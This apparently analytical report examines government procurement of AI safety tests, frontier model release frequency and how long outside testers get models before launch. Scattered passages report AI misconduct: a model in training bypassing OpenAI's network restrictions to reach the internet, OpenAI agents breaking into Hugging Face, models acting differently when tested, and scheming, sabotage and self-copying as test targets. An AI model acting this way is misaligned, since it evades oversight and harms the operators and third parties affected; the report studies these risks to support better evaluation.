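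In late August NIST ordered this kind of work from Analygence, a small cybersecurity firm in Maryland. The order is worth up to $2,095,338, according to HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), another contract-data record. It was to run for one year from 1 September. Starbridge, which also compiles contract data, gives 26 August as the effective date, and NIST staff last edited the official entry that day, so the order was more likely signed then than on 1 September.

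That date is 207 days after the reply deadline. The interval isn't a procurement lead time, because the public entry gives a solicitation number but no solicitation date. It is also uncertain whether the market research led to the order. Their subjects match closely, but NIST invited firms of all sizes to reply and then placed the order under a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST may have learned from the replies that an existing contract would suffice, or the two may have been separate efforts.

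NIST used a contract called NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Support Services. It is probably the five-year, $125 million agreement that Edwards (2024) described in June 2024 in *NIST Selects Analygence for 125M Cyber Vulnerability Processing Support Contract*. Analygence was then helping NIST process entries for NIST's public database of software weaknesses. If so, the contract was at least fourteen months old when NIST used it to buy tests of frontier models, and NIST had sought bids for it with more general cybersecurity work in mind.

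The first known order for chemical and biological testing came 338 days after the deadline for market-research replies, compared with 207 days for cyber testing. The cyber order was also more than six times as large. An existing contract probably explains part of the shorter wait for cyber. But NIST also rewrote the chemical and biological work partway through, and it began planning that purchase before the change of government. Comparing only two purchases isn't enough to separate these effects.

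Buying under an existing contract narrowed the choice of supplier. Only firms on the standing contract could bid for the cyber order, and two did. A company that specialised in evaluating frontier models but wasn't on the contract might still have worked as a subcontractor. NIST's chemical and biological competition was open to any qualified firm, and its winners included SecureBio and Signature Science, which already worked on biological risks from AI.

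NIST agreed to pay Analygence by the hour, which suits work that is hard to price in advance, such as building a simulated network. NIST committed $813,700 at the start, or 39% of the possible total. HigherGov lists 31 August 2026 as both the current and the latest possible end date, so the order had no option years. To keep the same people working after that date, NIST would have needed an extension or a new order.

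### Three notices that may have led nowhere

NIST has published at least three more sources sought notices for AI testing. Such notices do not commit an agency to anything, so they are not evidence that a contract followed.

On 5 March 2025 NIST (2025) asked firms about testing AI models' software engineering and AI research skills. It was interested in whether models could automate parts of their own development, and whether they might sabotage a project, deceive the people running it, or copy themselves out of the system they run on. Firms had ten days to reply. By NIST's estimate, federal registration takes longer than that, but firms needed it only to bid later. The work may since have gone out under another name as an order on an existing contract, as the cyber work appears to have done, or NIST may have dropped it.

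Six months later, NIST's *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025) made a much broader request, for suppliers that could write test data, label existing data and translate it. It was published on 23 September, with replies due by 10 October. The subjects included biology, cyber attacks, fraud, flattery of users and political preferences. NIST would set out the details of each job in a task order, which implies that it had some form of standing contract in mind.

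NIST wanted a contractor able to translate between any two of 19 listed languages, including Yoruba, Bengali and several dialects of Arabic, for a total of 171 possible pairs. It also asked for firms that could provide all three services, whereas in its chemical and biological market research a firm could offer a single task. Few companies can both write expert biology questions and translate from Korean into Yoruba. Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing datasets for security and safety* (2025) reported that NIST wanted one or more contractors, so firms may have been able to team up. Bundling the work would spare NIST from running three competitions, but it might exclude firms that specialize in one part. NIST did ask firms how it could make the purchase more competitive.

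NIST added that it might post any solicitation on SAM.gov or on eBuy, where agencies request quotes from firms that already hold General Services Administration contracts. If NIST chose eBuy, outsiders could easily miss the competition and learn of the purchase only from spending data.

### Hosting open-weight models

The purchase most closely tied to the speed of model releases is CAISI's search for a company to run open-weight models for it. In NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (24 February 2026), officials asked for a service that could "support newly-released models within the first few business days". They also wanted to scale up quickly without reserving all the computing power in advance, and for the host to keep no test data.

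A host that sets up a new model incorrectly can make it look less capable than it is, for example by breaking its ability to use software tools. NIST therefore asked for a validation checklist. Correct setup matters to testers as much as speed, because a fast result from a badly configured model would be misleading.

NIST had planned to request quotes in the second quarter of the fiscal year (by 31 March 2026) and to make the award by 30 June. That schedule allowed at most 126 days from notice to award, but because it was only a plan, the figure can't count as a measured time.

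On 10 March, the day replies were due, NIST issued a revised notice that extended the deadline to 16 March. The notice added requirements for direct access to the processors, access to the model without the usual chat formatting, stricter security controls, and keeping all machines and data in the United States. Officials did not change the rest of the schedule, which left only 15 days between the new deadline and the end of the quarter in which they expected to ask for quotes.

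No public solicitation or award under that title is known. NIST may have missed its dates, cancelled the purchase, or bought the service through an existing contract, since it had asked firms which government contracts already covered them. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, before the planned award date, so CAISI must have had some way to run the model or to pay someone else to run it. A better hosting service might still have made the evaluation quicker or more thorough.

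### The EU AI Office's tender

The EU AI Office sought outside help with AI safety through a single large tender (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), worth up to €9.08 million and divided into six lots. The Commission published an advance notice on 28 April 2025, and offers were due on 25 August. Winning bidders began announcing their wins in early February 2026.

Those announcements don't establish when the contracts were awarded. A firm could have announced its win during the standstill period, before it had a contract, or weeks after signing one. Each lot could also have its own signature date. Only the Commission's award notice and the signed contracts would establish the procurement lead time.

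About 160 days passed between the deadline for offers and the winners' announcements in early February. The Commission must have issued the full tender documents between the advance notice and the deadline. If it issued them on 28 April, the time from solicitation to the announcements was about 280 days. If it gave bidders only 30 days, a common minimum, the time was about 190 days. Even the lower figure is well above NIST's 114 days. The Commission was running six lots at once for a larger sum, and each lot may have attracted different bidders.

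The first announcements came more than five months after the deadline, while the European Court of Auditors found an average wait of about three months for member states' purchases.

### A quick British award for something else

The British government awarded £720,000 without a competition for work on the International AI Safety Report, a review in which experts from many countries summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI. The Procurement Act normally requires a buyer to publish a transparency notice before it makes a direct award. The government published the transparency notice on 23 April 2025 and the award notice 26 days later, on 19 May.

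That interval runs from one notice to the next, so it leaves out most of the buyer's work. The officials had chosen the supplier and prepared a legal justification before they published anything. They may also have signed the contract some days before the award notice.

The money paid for the report, not for tests of any model. Officials could use the same route for red-teaming only if they had legal grounds to skip a competition, which would be harder to argue when several firms sell similar services. No UK AISI testing contract is known to have dates this clear, so there is no British lead time to compare with NIST's. The example does show that the British government can commit hundreds of thousands of pounds to AI safety work within a month of making its plans public, once it has chosen a supplier.

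### The Scale AI agreement

The US institute also got a set of chemistry questions without buying it. It announced a research agreement with Scale AI in February 2025. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, came out about 20 months later, in October 2026. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, facilities and equipment, but it can't pay its partner. The official lead time doesn't apply because there was no solicitation or award.

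The agreement involved no competition, but its first published result took longer than any of the awards above. That could be because writing and checking 600 expert questions takes a long time, or because neither side treated the benchmark as urgent. The publication date is also a poor guide to when testers first had the questions, since CAISI could have used early batches privately for months.

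The interval between the announcement and the benchmark therefore can't show that research agreements are slower than contracts, but it does show that avoiding procurement doesn't guarantee a finished test quickly. The arrangement also gives the agency less control than a paid order would, because a partner that covers its own costs has to see some benefit in the work. Scale sells evaluation services, so it benefits commercially from a benchmark with a government partner's name on it.

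NIST still uses such agreements, and CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit. These agreements are attractive to a testing body with a small budget if the partner's interests match the government's needs.

### How far the cases can be compared

The intervals for these cases run between different events, so it would be a mistake to average them.

| Case | Count starts | Count stops | Length | What it measures |
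|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, chemical and biological tests | Solicitation | Agreements signed | 114 days | Procurement lead time |
| NIST, chemical and biological tests | Market research | First known order takes effect | At least 343 days | Full buying time, except for delivery |
| NIST, cyber tests | Deadline for market-research replies | Order takes effect | 207 days | Part of the full buying time, if the notice and the order belong together |
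| CAISI, model hosting | Market research | Latest planned award date | 126 days | A plan |
| EU AI Office, six lots | Deadline for offers | Winners' announcements | About 160 days | Evaluation of offers, with an uncertain end date |
| UK, International AI Safety Report | Transparency notice | Award notice | 26 days | Direct award, no testing |
| CAISI and Scale AI | Announcement of the agreement | First benchmark published | About 20 months | Joint research, no purchase |

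The missing purchases probably differ from the visible ones. Open competitions leave the most complete records, because the agency has to publish what it wants. Orders under standing contracts may appear only afterwards in spending databases, without a solicitation date, as the Analygence order did. Small purchases leave fewer records, and contracts for classified testing are unlikely to appear in any detail. A supplier may also subcontract the test writing to a specialist firm, which might then not appear in the government's notices at all.

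Many of these less visible purchases are probably quicker than an open competition, so the public cases may make governments look slower at buying tests than they usually are.

Lead-time statistics understate how long agencies wait because they leave out purchases that never led to a contract. If NIST never bought the hosting service or the tests of AI research skills, those waits are already longer than the 114 days it took to sign the chemical and biological agreements, and they are still growing.

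## How often are new frontier models released?

New frontier models come out between about once a week and about once every two months, depending on what counts as a release. A new model takes the top score on one widely used index about every seven weeks. OpenAI replaced its best model about every eight weeks in 2026. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released a notable model about once a week.

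### Models that set a new record

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, and the median model had kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Time in the lead is counted per model, so it also ends when a developer beats its own leading model.

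Half of the leaders lost the top spot in under seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4's, at just over three months. The lead changed 17 times in roughly 27 months, or about once every 49 days on average. This is almost the same as the median, so a few long leads aren't distorting the average. Including GPT-4's year in the lead would raise the average to about 66 days and barely change the median.

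Some of these records were set by very small margins. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in 2026 with a score of 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch publishes a margin of error with each score, and it also revises the index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI added seven benchmarks in July. A revision like that could move a one-point lead to a different model, which would change the number of past records.

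Record dates differ between indexes. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a competing index, ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second on 4 September, a day after OpenAI introduced Astra as its most intelligent model yet. A count of records on that index would therefore leave out Astra.

Even on a single index, the date of a record can be ambiguous. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, dates Fable 5.2's release to 9 November and Carbon's to 10 November. Artificial Analysis presumably scored Anthropic's model later, so Carbon held the record for a few days by scoring date but never by release date.

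Counting records also leaves out Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI tests some of those Chinese models, so a count of records would exclude part of its work.

### One developer's best model

OpenAI is the easiest developer to follow because it publishes a dated list of its releases. The table leaves out image and voice products. The November date comes from FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter that cites OpenAI's announcement. The other dates come from OpenAI.

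| Date in 2026 | Models | Days since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 22 |

The median gap in the table is 22 days, but that counts Sol, Luna and Terra, cheaper models that OpenAI sells alongside Astra. OpenAI replaced its best model only twice in this period, after 56 days and then after 75.

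Two gaps are too few to establish a pace, but earlier releases extend the series. Epoch's table dates GPT-5.2 Pro to 11 December 2025. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a list of the year's models in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, puts GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. There were therefore six replacements in the 341 days to 17 November, an average of one every 57 days. Leaving out GPT-5.3-Codex because it was a coding model raises the average to 68 days. The gaps were uneven, and OpenAI took at least 70 days to get from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, so the 75 days before GPT-6.2 Astra weren't unusual.

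The interval between Anthropic's frontier releases depends on whether its Opus and Fable models count as one line or two. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, 48 days later. The gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 was at least 66 days, because Fable 5.1 was already out by 4 September.

Google's release pace depends on which models are counted. It released seven Gemini models in 2026 before the Gemini 4 series. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro carried the "Pro" name that Google used for its stronger models, and the other six were lighter, faster Flash or Flash-Lite models. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon in October and Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within nine days in November, under names that replaced Pro and Flash. Someone who followed only Google's top tier would have had one release to test between January and September, while someone who followed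 every Gemini model would have had releases to test for most of the year.

### Any notable release

Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from four companies between 1 January and 18 November 2026, a period of 322 days. Dividing the days by the models gives these averages:

| Developer | Models | One model every |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | 23 days |
| Anthropic | 12 | 27 days |
| Google | 11 | 29 days |
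| Meta | 7 | 46 days |
| All four | 44 | 7 days |

Twelve of the 44 models came out between 7 October and 18 November, or about one every three and a half days. Before that, one came out about every nine days. When a newspaper picks out a busy period, the pace always looks faster, so the yearly average is the safer number to use.

The count treats variants as separate models, such as the three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI released in July, which shortens the interval. OpenAI's 14 models came out on nine or ten dates, which would be one date every 32 to 36 days. But the count includes only four companies. It leaves out all Chinese developers, including Alibaba, which released Qwen4-Max on 16 November, and smaller American firms such as Thinking Machines Lab. With those included, the interval for the whole field would be shorter than a week.

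A testing body that tried to cover every notable model would therefore never catch up. The UK institute planned to spend one to two weeks on even its lightest tier of tests, so a new model would usually arrive before the team finished testing the last one. Testers have to choose which releases to test fully, and a developer's own label is only a rough guide.

### What counts as a release for a tester

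Two products sometimes share the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5.2 is Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some enterprise customers. Testers could assess the model's capabilities using Mythos alone, but they would have to test Fable to find out whether its safeguards hold.

Safeguards can also change between versions. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. That's good for customers, but a tester would want to check whether more harmful requests also get through.

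A cheaper variant can matter as much as the flagship. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" for several kinds of work at one-fifth of Astra's standard price. FORSMILE relays a similar result for GPT-6.2, with Sol scoring within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. Both comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. If they hold for dangerous tasks too, someone who wanted to run thousands of cyber attacks would probably choose Sol, even though Sol set no record.

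Limited releases raise the opposite problem, because a count of models open to the public misses them. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, and PYMNTS reported that the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. A government cyber team might well care more about it than about most of the 44.

Rollouts can also take weeks, so the release date is open to interpretation. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and began bringing GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October, 34 days later. The October date is the important one for studying misuse by the general public, while the September date is more relevant to misuse by skilled customers.

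A model's name may not identify which version is being tested, either. Epoch's entry for GPT-5.2 Pro specifies a dated version, used through the web application. Developers can release a new checkpoint (a saved state of a model's training) under an existing product name. Results for the older version may then no longer apply, even though nothing new has appeared on the developer's list.

The earliest date that matters is when a developer starts using a new model internally, before selling it, and that date usually isn't public. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an OpenAI safety paper, explains that during internal use, OpenAI's staff can connect a model to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages and code, which increases the risk. Testing on the day of public launch is already late if the concern is that a model will act against its operators. Dario Amodei,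 the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to require risk assessments before a company uses a model internally, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

For most planning purposes, the seven-week interval is the most useful of these figures because it roughly tracks when test questions become too easy. A model that sets a record is the most likely to answer them all. A body that buys red-teamers' time would do better to plan around the weekly figure and then decide which releases to skip.

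### Pauses and withheld releases

While these models were coming out, the two leading developers were slowing parts of their work. Anthropic had already held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post).

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: a security incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's risk framework. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later.

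AI companies can release models during a training pause because the models they sell have already finished training. On 20 September, a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, probably during the halt.

A day before that release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI described full safety cases like those used in aviation as an aspiration, so it is still unclear how much time this will add.

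OpenAI's version numbers also have a gap, going straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra even though Sol and Terra had 6.1 versions. Grande (2026) reported that the leaders of both companies said they had decided to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been one of those models.

On 18 November, the day after GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家, the company says the new requirement for safety cases will slow the pace of releases but give it more confidence to go ahead.

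Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training Anthropic's next model. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, will now start in January at the earliest. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

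In September, Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Slowing down also puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. OpenAI has acknowledged that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

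Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The post adds that Anthropic had told investors about a pre-training delay of "more than a month" in October, and that it kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 arriving ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company went public. The post accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The point about products matters most here, and the release dates support it.

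### Has the interval lengthened?

The pace of frontier model releases had not slowed as of late November 2026. The four companies in Amar Ujala's count released models faster in the autumn than earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new leading models in November, and the top place on the Artificial Analysis index changed again that month.

The best evidence for a slowdown is that the gap between OpenAI's flagship releases grew from 56 days to 75. But this compares only two gaps, and OpenAI had already had a gap of at least 70 days in the spring, before any of the autumn's pauses.

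OpenAI could still be right that its requirements make its releases slower than they would otherwise be, even if the interval between releases hasn't grown. If its models are improving faster than they were a year ago, the company could hold each one back for some weeks and still release them as often as before.

Anthropic's delay is also too recent to show up in the release pace. Pre-training comes long before a release, so starting in January instead of November would probably postpone a launch well into 2027. Amodei has said the delay could be extended if security isn't good enough by January, and that smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic can also keep improving models it has already pre-trained and release them as new versions.

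The pause on general releases should have a quicker effect. If Anthropic releases nothing new by 27 December, the time since its last release will exceed the 48 days between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. By mid-January, it would also exceed the gap between the last two Fable models. For OpenAI, the comparable date is 31 January, 75 days after GPT-6.2 Astra.

Legislation could bring a larger change. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's own rule is 14 days. Even a 60-day wait is longer than the seven weeks a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index. But developers could still sell the model during the wait, so the rule would lengthen the release interval only if they had come to depend on their newest models to build the next ones.

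## How long do outside testers have a model before it is released?

In the few cases with public dates, government testers had a frontier model for about a week before its release, and sometimes less. Private testers had between less than a week and four weeks. NIST took 114 days to sign its agreements for chemical and biological tests, about four times as long as the longest of these testing periods. A purchase that starts when testers receive the model will therefore almost certainly not finish before the release.

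Most of the dates come from testers' own reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the documents that include a duration. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some mistakes may remain. For instance, it credits "Stein et al." with a sentence that also appears in a footnote of *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The name may be wrong, but both sources report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

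### Published windows

A testing window can mean the calendar time between first access and release, or the time testers spent working. For OpenAI's o1-preview, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, got the model on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September. OpenAI released it on 12 September. METR got access nine days before release but had six days for testing, two of them on a weekend.

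The calendar gaps in the tables below are calculated from the dates in miclchen's list, and the last column gives the time the developer or tester reported.

**Government testers**

| Model and release date | Tester | First access to release | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days, if access began with testing | 8 days |
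| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not public | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not public | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not public | One week |

**Private testers**

| Model and release date | Tester | First access to release | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
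| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not public | One week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not public | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not public | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | Not public | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Not public | Two weeks |
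| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not public | 8 days |

Outside testers had access to o3 and o4-mini before release for 15 days according to OpenAI's system card, and for three weeks according to METR's report. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

Governments get less time than private testers in the tables, but every government entry is for an Anthropic model and most of the private ones are for OpenAI models, so the difference could be between the two companies. OpenAI gave both government institutes early access to o3, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety organisation, but it didn't say for how long. The two models with both kinds of tester show no clear difference. UK AISI and Apollo both had under a week with Sonnet 4.5. For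 Opus 4.6, Apollo got its first version 12 days before release, but that date is weak evidence of how long it could test.

SecureBio, one of the five firms with NIST agreements for chemical and biological testing, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. At least one of NIST's suppliers has therefore seen a new model before release without waiting for a NIST order.

The tables don't show whether testing windows are shrinking. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and its red-teamers started testing GPT-4o roughly two and a half months before that model came out. Neither figure measures how long an individual tester had access. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, which is too vague to compare. The list also leaves out every model whose developer disclosed no duration.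 Testers who felt rushed may be more likely to mention how long they had, which would make the published windows shorter than is typical.

There seems to be no public record of exactly how long outside testers had access to any model since GPT-5.5. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a version without the usual safeguards ("railfree"), the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), a setup guide and answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). METR published its findings on 26 June, 13 days before the release date OpenAI lists, so METR must have had the model for at least that long. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* has entries for GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark but gives no durations.

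### What a short window prevents

Apollo Research got a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January, ten days before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. According to the system card, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and "decided to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage. Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

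UK AISI tested the model in three working days, and CAISI tested the same model in one week. The difference probably lies in the kind of test. A team with finished question sets can run them on a new model within days. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users. Models can behave differently when they know they are being tested, a finding that UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* attributes to earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI. If a model recognises the usual scenarios, its good behaviour in them proves little, and the testers have to invent new ones.

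Apollo's refusal at least gave readers of the system card an accurate picture. If Apollo had run its old tests and reported nothing alarming, many readers would have found that reassuring.

Charnock and colleagues argue that extra time lets testers design tests for the particular model, then adapt, debug and rerun them. This reduces both false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate the danger. For example, a faulty tool connection can make a model fail a hacking task it could otherwise do, or a tester can mistake one lucky success for a reliable skill. Both mistakes are easier to catch on a second or third run.

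UK AISI planned to spend one to two weeks on its lightest tier of tests. Three working days with Opus 4.6 is too short even for that tier, and the eight days with Opus 4.5 would cover it but not the heavier tiers.

Developers also need time after the tests to respond to the results. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before release. UK AISI first got Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic launched it the following Monday. If the institute had found a serious problem on the Friday, Anthropic would have had to respond over the weekend or postpone the launch. Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

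A developer can give outside testers more time by sharing an unfinished version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and o3, but the public may then get a noticeably different model. OpenAI gave testers both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. This seems a sensible compromise, because testers can develop their methods on an early version and check the important results on a launch candidate.

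How much testers can do in a week also depends on what kind of access they get. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible words. With white-box access, testers can examine all the model's internals and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, but that a large jump in ability calls for white-box access. Word probabilities can save time because they make measurements less noisy, so testers need fewer repeated runs.

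Short testing windows have a reasonable defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. A week can be enough to check a developer's result with existing tests, but it is poorly suited to finding a danger that nobody has written a test for.

Longer windows also have drawbacks for developers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that staff have to supervise outside testers, that leaks become more likely as access deepens, and that a long evaluation can interfere with a release schedule. Holding back a finished model for four weeks would take more than half as long as the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index. The delay could be shorter if outside testing began while the developer was still doing its own final work. Charnock and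 colleagues think that companies can manage the other problems with ordinary measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a single liaison for the testers.

### The 20-day norm

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments from July 2025 that developers can sign, calls at least 20 business days of testing "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, gives the same figure but is slightly softer, calling it "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Both quotations are from miclchen's list.

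Twenty business days is four weeks. The table compares that with the windows since the Code came out, counting Monday to Friday.

| Model | Tester | Weekdays | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 20 at most | 100% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | About 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 6, or 8 if the "8 days" were working days | 30–40% |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 5 | 25% |
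| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | CAISI | About 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 | 15% |

GPT-5 reaches 20 only if METR kept its access until the day before release, which isn't clear from public information. METR's active work took about three weeks.

No government tester got even half the norm, but that doesn't prove that a developer broke a commitment. The Code's passage covers evaluation methods in general, so a company could argue that weeks of testing by its own staff count towards the 20 days. AEF-1 allows shorter tests of models that aren't substantially new, and a developer could say that Opus 4.6 was a modest step from Opus 4.5. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the Code doesn't explain what "appropriate" access for outside evaluators means in practice. They wrote in January 2026 that outside testers still got "days rather than weeks", and the later windows in the table,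 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, are consistent with that.

### The American 30-day window

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, was meant to give the US government more time with the models that are best at hacking. It allows the government 30 days of access before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. According to the Federal Register, these partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

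The partners may get the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then gave its partners two weeks, government testers would first see the model 44 days before public release. Any 30-day period includes at least 20 weekdays, so a developer that used the whole period would roughly meet the European norm, apart from public holidays.

But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. Developers can share a model for three days or not at all.

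The window is also narrow because it covers only models that the National Security Agency singles out for their cyber abilities. A model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon, but only average at hacking, would have no window under the order, so testers would have to rely on CAISSI's voluntary agreements. CAISSI isn't guaranteed a place even for covered models, because the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the design of the scheme, and NIST's director is only one of the officials they consult.

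Deciding whether a model is covered could also use up some of the 30 days. But the order lets developers ask about models still under development, so a company that asks early could settle the question before that period begins.

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, they had met the deadline and talks about next steps were under way. The finished framework covers only cyber tests and is still voluntary, so it requires nothing of a developer that stays out. The details that would matter most to testers don't seem to be public, including how many days developers actually give them, which developers have joined, and which agency's staff run the tests.

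### Evaluators inside the company

Some testers now argue that a longer window before release would still miss the worst problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three reasons why such tests fall short. A model can do harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outside tester can't examine by querying the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

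Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two reasons hold regardless of who gives them.

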